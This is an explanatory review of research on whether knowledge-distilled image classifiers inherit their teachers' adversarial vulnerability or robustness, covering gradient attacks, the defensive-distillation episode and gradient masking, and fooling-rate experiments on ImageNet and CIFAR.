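# Do distilled students inherit their teachers' adversarial vulnerability and robustness?

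## What would it mean for a student to inherit its teacher's weakness or robustness?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a trained network, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly to compress a large, accurate teacher into a student small enough to run on a phone. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Researchers have studied both mostly in image classifiers, where the practical concern is whether a small change to a photograph that fools the teacher also fools the student. A related question is whether a student of a teacher that resists such changes will resist them too, even if the student was never trained on altered images.

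### How distillation works

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. They divide each logit z by a temperature T before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

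An ordinary classifier has T = 1. Suppose that, for a photograph of a BMW, a teacher's logits are 8 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot" (the objects are Hinton and colleagues' example, and the numbers are only for illustration). At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which are hardly more informative than the label alone. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which show more clearly that the teacher's output places the car much closer to a truck than to a vegetable. A full set of class probabilities like this is called soft labels.

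The student trains on a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, q^{\text{student}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\left(-\log p^{\text{student}}_{y}\right)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature T and is zero when they agree exactly. The second is the ordinary classification loss, where p is the student's probability at T = 1 for the true label y. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the first term in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² restores them. The distillation weight α sets how much of the training goes into copying the teacher.

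Distillation experiments differ widely in α, and therefore in how strongly they push the student to match its teacher. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, mostly set α to 1, so those students never saw a true label. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, weighted the true labels and the teacher equally for one pair of networks. For another pair, they gave the true labels a weight of 1.0 and the teacher 0.2, so the weights did not add up to one.

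A student can learn more from its teacher than the answers on its training images. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on its own and 74 when it also matched the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against the class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Soft labels can therefore pass on a teacher's behaviour on inputs missing from the student's training set, and attacked images are also missing from it. However, the loss above constrains the student only at the clean training images, not a short distance away from them.

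### How attacks work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that changes too small to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image it had got right. Theorists are still working out why; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several attempts at an explanation. Given an image x that the classifier gets right and an attack radius ε, an adversarial example is any image within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

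Random noise of that size does very little. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors in one small network, while tailored changes averaging 0.058 made it fail on every image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that many small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

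The same reasoning gives a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the input gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the network's loss L changes as the input changes, and takes one full step uphill:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. This is a white-box attack, since it needs full access to those weights. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single leap with many small steps of size η, and after each one pulls the image back inside the attack radius (the operation Π):

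$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Attacks with more steps lowered a hardened network's accuracy further in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

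Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs attacked specifically against that model. Any measured value is only an upper limit, because an attack that fails may have been too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to its loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack cannot use it to find a perturbation. This is a form of gradient masking. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is a white-box attack of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, works only by querying the network.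 Over more than 50 published models, AutoAttack cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. It has since become a common way to measure robustness. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard used it to score more than 120 defences.

### How a teacher becomes robust

Most robust teachers in this literature owe their resistance to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

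$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ, within the attack radius, that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the average loss under that worst change small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the attacked versions. It then generates new attacks, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights.

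Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues took seven PGD steps for every batch on CIFAR-10, and their network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design trained in the ordinary way. Goldblum and colleagues saw the heavy computation as a reason to care about inheritance. If robustness passes through distillation, a laboratory could adversarially train the teacher once and then produce any number of robust students with little computation. Their paper also proposes adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which shows the student attacked images during training and teaches it to match the teacher's answers to the clean versions. Clean-input distillation, where the student never sees an attacked image, is the harder test of inheritance because any robustness in the student must have come through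 the teacher's outputs.

### Two questions that need different attacks

"Inheriting vulnerability" and "inheriting robustness" sound like opposite ends of one scale. They are different measurements, made with attacks on different networks.

To test whether students share their teacher's weakness, Ojha and colleagues ran a five-step gradient attack against the teacher on 5,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They kept only the altered images that changed the teacher's prediction and showed them to the students. The fooling rate is the share of these images that also change a student's prediction. An adversarial example made on one model is said to transfer when it also fools another.

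To test for inherited robustness, the experimenter uses full access to the student's weights to craft new adversarial examples against it, rather than reusing the teacher's. The student's accuracy on these examples is its robust accuracy.

A distilled student and an independent one can differ in how often the teacher's adversarial examples fool them, yet have the same robust accuracy. In one of Ojha and colleagues' settings, out of every 1,000 images that fooled the teacher, about 520 fooled the student trained on its soft labels and 442 fooled an independent student, a network of the same architecture trained on the same data without a teacher. Goldblum and colleagues used twenty steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 to attack an ordinarily trained network and a distilled student of the same architecture directly. Both had about 95% accuracy on clean images, and both fell to 0.0% under attack. The datasets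 differ, so these numbers do not describe a single pair of students, but one pair could show both patterns. The fooling rate depends on whether a particular image altered to fool the teacher also fools the student, while robust accuracy depends on whether any altered image within the radius does, and there are a great many such images around an ordinary network. For example, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, generated 100 separate adversarial examples for each of 1,000 digits on a single small network.

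It follows that surviving the teacher's attacks is poor evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues measured one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against the same seven-step attack computed on different networks:

| Network on which the attack was computed | Accuracy of the tested network |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
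| The tested network itself | 50.0% |

Anyone who tried only the attacks from the ordinarily trained copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

### What to compare the student with

A fooling rate alone doesn't show inheritance, because independently trained networks also share many failures. Early on, Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks built on one of their digit classifiers caused error rates of 2% to 87% in the others, depending on the pair. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 copies of one architecture on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, and attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the others 36% of the time on average. With small networks on MNIST, the figure was 8%. A distilled student that falls for a third of its teacher's adversarial examples may therefore have inherited nothing. Only the excess over the independent student's fooling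 rate can count as inheritance. In the ImageNet example above, that excess is roughly 8 points out of 52.

Both students must also be tested on the same images. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) describes attacks on four models that classify digits and share an architecture and training data. For each of 25 images, the attacks could fool any chosen subset of the four and leave the others unaffected. How often two models fail together therefore depends partly on the attack, so rates from different attacks are hard to compare.

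Distillation might also make a student more fragile in general, so that all adversarial examples, including its teacher's, fool it more often. This could be mistaken for inheriting the teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues checked for this with attacks made on a network other than the teacher. For one teacher and student, the teacher's attacks fooled the independent student 62.3% of the time and the student trained on soft labels 69.7% of the time, a gap of about 7 points. Attacks made on the outside network fooled them 69.0% and 70.5% of the time, a gap of 1.5 points, so most of the first gap was specific to the teacher. The raw rates alone would have hidden this, because the outside network's attacks fooled both students more often than the teacher's did.

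Distilled students also tend to be slightly more accurate than independent ones, which could affect how they respond to attack. Ojha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one, and their fooling rates were still higher. The independent students trained on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data and the distilled ones for 100. This difference seems unlikely to matter much, though the paper does not isolate its effect.

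Ojha and colleagues count a student as fooled whenever its prediction changes, whether or not it gives the teacher's wrong answer. Their fooling rate can therefore include cases where the student is vulnerable to the same inputs as its teacher but makes different errors. Katzir and Elovici measured the rate both ways on CIFAR-10, and the average rate fell from 36% to 23% when the second network had to make the same mistake as the first.

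Testing for inherited robustness requires different comparisons. Attacking an independent student directly shows how much robustness comes from the architecture and data alone. A second control, a student distilled from a non-robust teacher, isolates the effect of distillation, and Goldblum and colleagues' figure of 0.0% comes from this control. If the student of a robust teacher scores well above both, the teacher's robustness is the likely cause, provided that the attack was strong enough to expose a student that only looks robust. The older experiments are weaker on this last point than they appear. Goldblum and colleagues measured robust accuracy in 2019 with twenty steps of PGD, a year before AutoAttack existed, so their positive figures are best read as upper limits.

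## Does distillation by itself make a network harder to fool?

The best-known case of a network that only looked robust came from defensive distillation, a method Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained both the teacher and the student on clean images, and the teacher had no special resistance to attack, so any protection had to come from the distillation procedure.

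### The method and its reported success

Papernot and colleagues wanted resilience instead of compression, so they gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the true labels, dividing its logits by a temperature T well above 1.
2. Run the training images through the teacher at the same temperature and save its soft labels.
3. Train the student on those soft labels alone, again at temperature T.
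4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student goes into use.

Attackers exploit steep gradients, and Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to produce a smoother network. For a badly written 7, a teacher might give a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", and a student that learns from those numbers has no reason to become certain. They also differentiated the softmax to see how strongly each output probability q responds to a pixel x:

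$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{q_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l q_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

For fixed logits z, raising the temperature reduces this response. The temperature returns to 1 at test time, but they expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights. They said this step needed further formal analysis.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method with one attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It uses the network's gradients to find the pixels that would most push the image towards a chosen wrong class, and sets them to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network outputs the chosen class or more than 112 pixel values have changed. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

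| Temperature in training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20 the distilled digit classifier scored 99.05% on clean images, against 99.51% without distillation, and the CIFAR-10 classifier gained slightly. A second test, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), seemed to confirm that the defence worked. Distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate of fast gradient sign attacks on the digit classifier from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

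The row for T = 1 isolates the effect of copying a teacher, because the student matched the teacher's soft labels without a raised temperature. In that row, the attack did slightly worse on digits and slightly better on photographs, so nearly all of the apparent protection came from the temperature.

### Why the attacks failed

The calculation above holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. The teacher learns from true labels, so its loss is lowest when it gives the right class a probability close to 1. Dividing the logits by 40 flattens the probabilities, and training compensates by making the logits roughly 40 times larger. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs at the same temperature, so its logits become large too. At test time the temperature is 1, so these large logits are no longer divided by 40.

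Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than that of the second-highest class. The second class then gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the gap grows fortyfold, to 200, that probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the second class and exactly 1 for the correct class.

This removes the signal that most attacks follow. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to each logit is

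$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When p is also exactly 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, every one of these gradients is zero, and so is the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the input gradient, so a tiny gradient would be enough for it, but zero has no sign.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. So if high-temperature training only scaled up the logits, the network would classify every image exactly as before, including every adversarial one. This kind of gradient masking hides adversarial examples from an attacker without removing them.

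When measured, the logits grew by somewhat less than a factor of T. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of a digit classifier's logits summed to an average of 5.8 without distillation and 482 after distillation at T = 100, an increase of about 83 times. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) reports an increase of about 15 times at T = 30 in a network that told two digits apart.

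The original experiments contained signs of the problem. Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradient for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 after distillation at T = 100. They used 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small, so many of these gradients were probably exact zeros. Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother network. They also counted it in the method's favour that the network's confidence rose with temperature, averaging about 99.6% for correct answers at T = 20.

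### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack by dividing the distilled network's logits by T before computing the gradient, which restored the gradient, and by slightly changing how JSMA ranks pixels. On digits at T = 100, the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. The modified attack produced the targeted wrong class on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

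In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. For a chosen wrong class t, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the logit of class t is below the largest other logit, and a search over the constant c finds a good balance between the two terms. κ sets the margin by which the logit of class t must exceed the others, and is zero in the basic attack. Because f uses logits, its gradient does not vanish no matter how confident the network is.

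They made three versions, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images against networks distilled at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it had to change the image, though, so the 100% alone does not show that distillation was useless. The average size of the change is more informative. These figures are for wrong classes picked at random, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

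| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion is fair for digits but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures rose by about 80%. Still, a change of 0.023 is about 6/255, within the usual attack radius of 8/255.

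They also trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But temperature had a correlation of only −0.05 with the average Euclidean distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack, so raising the temperature had made JSMA less effective without moving the adversarial examples further away.

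Katzir and Elovici later argued that a simpler attack could break the defence. A targeted attack gets a stronger signal than an untargeted one because it tries to reduce the loss for a chosen wrong class, where p − y is about 0 − 1 = −1, rather than increase the loss for the true class, where p − y is about 1 − 1 = 0. In their two-digit network, a single-step targeted attack was enough. Carlini and Wagner, however, had listed a targeted form of the fast gradient sign method among the attacks that failed. The results may differ because of the software. A program that computes the softmax before the loss can round the wrong class's probability to zero and lose the gradient, whereas one that computes the two together keeps it.

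Katzir and Elovici went too far when they also claimed that no network can block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn. They reasoned that attacks and learning depend on the same gradient, but a defence can keep the gradient if following it leads to no adversarial example within the attack radius. Adversarial training aims for this, and Mądry and colleagues used it to train a partly robust network, which shows that it can work.

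### Attacks made on an undefended network

An attacker can also use another network's gradients instead of the distilled network's. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and five colleagues, describes training an undistilled substitute to imitate the distilled network, computing the fast gradient sign attack on the substitute, and showing the resulting images to the distilled network. This succeeded against networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, although the same attack failed when computed directly on those networks.

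Carlini and Wagner made the test stricter by raising κ, the parameter in their formula that controls the margin by which the first network misclassifies an adversarial example. Between two ordinary digit classifiers, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the examples came from an undefended network and the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network was therefore somewhat harder to fool with transferred examples, but every example still fooled it once the margin was large enough. The undefended network was not the distilled network's teacher, so this result measures transfer in general rather than inheritance.

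Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could now evade the original method and proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The student has an extra output class for suspicious inputs, and its training labels combine the true class with a measure of the teacher's uncertainty about each image. On digits, attacks crafted on substitute networks did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the protection no longer came from gradient masking. They called the evaluation preliminary. Because their student no longer copied the teacher's class probabilities, its resistance is also weak evidence about ordinary distillation.

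*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that the original method also did poorly on text, with only a slight gain in robustness on two datasets. The attack used gradients to decide which words mattered most but never added them to the input, which the paper suggests is one reason masking offered so little protection.

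### What an ordinary teacher passes on

If temperature produced the effect, the teacher should be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici tested this by training a single network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a high temperature, with no teacher, and then setting the temperature to 1. They report that this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a defensively distilled one, though they give no figures. The result counts against the explanation given by Papernot and colleagues, who had attributed the effect to the information about similar classes in the teacher's soft labels.

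In a 2019 test on CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary teacher into two students at a temperature of 30, and all three networks scored 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. The teacher and one student were ResNet18s, standard 18-layer image networks, and scored 94.75% and 94.92% on clean images. The other student, a small phone network called MobileNetV2, scored 93.53% on clean images.

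Plain PGD worked so well on these students despite the high distillation temperature, probably because Goldblum and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained teacher, whose logits were of normal size. A student that matches those logits, with both networks' outputs softened by the same temperature, ends up with logits of normal size too. In defensive distillation, the teacher itself trains at high temperature, and the student copies its inflated logits. If this explanation is right, ordinary distillation at high temperature doesn't protect a student or make it look protected.

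A claim of robustness that rests only on weak attacks is provisional, because a stronger attack could lower any score above 0.0%. JSMA and the fast gradient sign method both gave impressive results for a defence that had barely moved the adversarial examples. The same caution applies to students of robust teachers. Carlini and Wagner recommended attacking the defended network directly with a strong method and checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network fail to transfer to it. If examples made on another network fool a student more often than attacks computed on the student's own gradients, those gradients are probably masked.

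## Do attacks made on a teacher fool its student more than an independent model?

The attacks on defensive distillation used gradients from either the student itself or an unrelated network, so they could not show whether a student shares its teacher's weak points. Ojha and colleagues tested this directly (NeurIPS 2023). On ImageNet, images that fooled a convolutional teacher fooled its distilled students 4 to 17 percentage points more often than they fooled an independent student. When the teacher was a transformer, they found no clear difference.

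### The networks and the attack

Ojha and colleagues used four pairs of teacher and student. In the first, the 50-layer ResNet50 taught the 18-layer ResNet18. In the second, VGG19, an older 19-layer design, taught its 11-layer version, VGG11. In the third, VGG19 taught a ResNet18, which tests whether weaknesses pass between designs. These are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. In the fourth pair, the student was again a ResNet18, but the teacher was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others.

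The untargeted attack changed ResNet50's prediction on 84.8% of the 5,000 images, VGG19's on 87.2% and the transformer's on 85.8%. That left between 4,200 and 4,400 successful images to test each student on.

### Three ways of copying the teacher

Each pair had an independent student and three kinds of distilled student, all trained on clean images. One kind learned to match the teacher's soft labels, as in ordinary distillation.

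Another kind, trained with a method called Hint, matched the teacher's features, the numbers that a network computes in its middle layers. For ResNet50 and ResNet18, the match was made after the second of the network's main stages. The two networks' features can differ in size, so a small learned function r converts the student's features s before the comparison with the teacher's features t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hint}} = \| r(s) - t \|^2$$

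The last kind used contrastive representation distillation (CRD), which also works on features but looks at pairs of images. The student's features for an image should be recognisably related to the teacher's features for the same image, and unrelated to the teacher's features for other images. If h(s, t) is the estimated probability that two sets of features came from the same image, the loss for image i is, in outline,

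$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRD}} = -\log h(s_i, t_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} \log\left(1 - h(s_i, t_j)\right)$$

Every distilled student also learned from the true labels, through the ordinary classification loss.

### What the students did with the teacher's adversarial examples

The table gives fooling rates in per cent. Each figure is an average over two students trained from different random seeds.

| Teacher and student | Independent | Soft labels | Hint | CRD |
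|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | 44.2 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 2.4 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.3 |
| VGG19, VGG11 | 62.3 ± 0.4 | 69.7 ± 0.7 | 79.8 ± 0.1 | 70.5 ± 0.8 |
| VGG19, ResNet18 | 36.2 ± 0.0 | 43.0 ± 0.1 | 47.7 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 0.1 |
| Transformer, ResNet18 | 21.9 ± 0.2 | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 ± 0.1 | 23.5 ± 0.3 |

In the first three rows, every distilled student is fooled at a higher rate than the independent one. The gap is modest in most cases and largest for the VGG11 trained with Hint, which resisted about 20 images in 100, compared with 38 for the independent VGG11.

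Much of the fooling rate is unrelated to distillation. The same VGG19 images fooled an independent VGG11 62% of the time and an independent ResNet18 only 36% of the time. This 26-point difference is larger than the increase from any distillation method on ImageNet. VGG11's similarity to VGG19 may explain part of the difference, but the control experiment below suggests that VGG11 is also easy to fool in general.

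The transformer's adversarial examples rarely fooled any ResNet18, and distillation hardly changed this. Distillation did raise the students' accuracy on clean images slightly, from 70.0% to between 70.4% and 70.6%. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher without becoming noticeably more vulnerable to that teacher's adversarial examples. Ojha and colleagues suspect that the two designs learn the task too differently for current distillation methods to reconcile them. In a separate measurement with another transformer teacher, Swin-Tiny, a distilled ResNet18's internal features were about as unlike the teacher's as an independent student's were. This fits their explanation, though the fooling test used only one transformer.

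They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three other pairs of convolutional networks and another 5,000 test images:

| Teacher and student | Independent | Soft labels | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 62.6 | 49.4 |
| VGG13, VGG8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| ResNet50, MobileNetV2 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 46.1 |

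The fooling rate rose again in all nine comparisons, and in the first row it rose far more than it had on ImageNet. The teacher, WRN-40-2, is a wide variant of ResNet, while the student, ShuffleNetV1, is a small network of a different design made for phones. Matching features still raised the student's fooling rate from 31% to 63%, so weaknesses can pass between networks of different designs, at least when both are convolutional. The paper gives no error bars.

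### Is the increase specific to the teacher?

To rule out a general loss of resistance, Ojha and colleagues also attacked a ResNet18 that had played no part in training the VGG11 students. The full results include the students that matched features:

| Network the attack was made on | Independent VGG11 | Soft labels | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, the teacher | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
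| ResNet18, unrelated | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

The bottom row shows that the students were slightly more fragile in general. Subtracting that effect leaves about 6 of the 7.5 extra points for the student trained on soft labels, and about 16 of the 17.5 for the one trained with Hint. The rates in the bottom row also had room to rise, since the teacher's attack fooled the Hint student almost 80% of the time. The control supports the conclusion that these students picked up something particular to VGG19.

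It is less clear whether the students picked up the weaknesses of this one VGG19 or those of VGG19s in general, because the unrelated network had a different design from the teacher and also played no part in the students' training. A better control would attack a second VGG19, trained from a different random start. If its adversarial examples also fooled the distilled students unusually often, the students would have acquired weaknesses common to VGG19s rather than ones specific to their teacher. Ojha and colleagues did not report such a test, and they ran the control with the unrelated network for only one of their pairs.

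Greater accuracy does not explain the increase either, because the distilled students were about as accurate as the independent model. The independent ResNet18 scored 70.03% on clean images, while the students distilled from ResNet50 scored 69.23% with soft labels, 70.05% with Hint and 69.79% with CRD.

Training on soft targets could change how a network responds to attack even if the targets held no information from a teacher. Ojha and colleagues tested this for a different property, how steady a network's answers stay when an image's colours change. They compared a student trained on soft labels, made by adding random noise to the true labels, with a student whose teacher gave steady answers under colour changes. The noisy labels made the student's answers only marginally steadier, while the real teacher made them much steadier. A fooling-rate test with a student trained on noisy labels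 would have been useful here.

### How much could be chance?

Each of these small error bars is based on only two students. The widest, ±2.4 points, is for the ResNet18 trained on soft labels. If it is the standard error, which for two runs is half the gap between them, the two students had fooling rates of about 49.5% and 54.4%. Even the lower rate is 5 points above the independent students' average.

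The choice of images also adds some uncertainty. With about 4,200 images, the standard error of the difference between two fooling rates is at most about 1 point. Most of the differences for convolutional teachers are several times larger. The differences of about 1.5 points for the transformer's students are too small to interpret, and so is the slight general fragility seen in the control.

Across both datasets, distillation raised the fooling rate in all 18 comparisons with convolutional teachers. These comparisons are not independent, because the three distilled students in each row share a teacher and a baseline. The rate rose in all six rows, which would happen one time in 64 if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each row.

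The larger gap in the evidence is that each pair had only one teacher, so the error bars don't measure how the result would change with a different teacher of the same design.

### How much transfer varies between independent networks

Katzir and Elovici studied this variation in much more detail, though without distillation. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they attacked one of 101 copies of VGG19, making 100 separate adversarial examples from each of 100 test images. They then recorded what share of the other 100 copies each of the 10,000 examples fooled.

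Whether an adversarial example transfers depends heavily on the image it came from, so individual examples vary widely around the 36% average. The standard deviation was 45 points across all the examples but averaged 19 points among examples made from the same photograph. The 45-point figure is suspiciously high. With an average of 36%, the standard deviation could not exceed 48 points, and it would reach 48 only if every example fooled either all of the networks or none. Katzir and Elovici describe examples that fool all of them as extremely rare. But their experiment on handwritten digits shows the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 18 points overall and 2 points within a single image.

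It is therefore better to compare students on many different photographs than on many attacks made from a few. Ten thousand examples made from 100 photographs contain much less independent information than ten thousand made from different photographs. The ImageNet test is well designed by this standard, since its examples, at least 4,200 of them, all come from different photographs and every student of a given teacher saw the same ones.

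The 45 points measure variation between examples, so they do not mean that networks' average fooling rates typically differ by anything like that much. Katzir and Elovici do not report the spread of those averages, which would be the natural comparison for the increase in distilled students. The closest substitute comes from the ImageNet tests, each of which included two independent students. Within each pair, the rates differed by less than 1 point, if the error bars are again half the gap.

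To see how much the attacked network matters, Katzir and Elovici trained another VGG19 from a new random start, attacked it with identical settings, and compared each adversarial example with its counterpart from the first network. In 80% of cases, either both examples transferred or neither did. Many of these matches came from examples that fooled no network at all, and without them agreement fell to 27%. The 27% figure exaggerates the disagreement because it leaves out many cases where the results matched, but retraining the attacked network clearly changed which examples transferred. A distillation experiment with several teachers of the same design would show whether the average increase changes as well.

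Fooling rates can even be higher between classifiers that share neither a design nor a training method than between similar ones. Adversarial examples from their digit network fooled other networks of its kind only 8% of the time, but fooled random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees, 74% of the time. The forests may simply have been fragile.

The percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable. Katzir and Elovici used the HopSkipJump attack, which searches for images that only just cross into the wrong class. The gradient attack on the ImageNet teachers keeps raising the loss and can push an image further into that class. Carlini and Wagner found that examples transfer more often when they fool the network they were made on by a wider margin, so the choice of attack alone could change the baseline considerably.

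### How hard did the students try to copy?

In most of the ImageNet pairs, matching the teacher's soft labels contributed a small share of the loss. Ojha and colleagues report these weights:

| Teacher and student | Weight on true labels | Weight on soft labels | Increase in fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.8 points |
| VGG19, VGG11 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.5 points |
| VGG19, ResNet18 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.8 points |
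| Transformer, ResNet18 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 points |

The increase is about the same in the first three rows, although the weights are very different. This doesn't show that the weight has no effect, because the networks also change from row to row. Isolating the effect would require varying the weight while keeping the same teacher and student, and the paper reports no fooling rates for that comparison.

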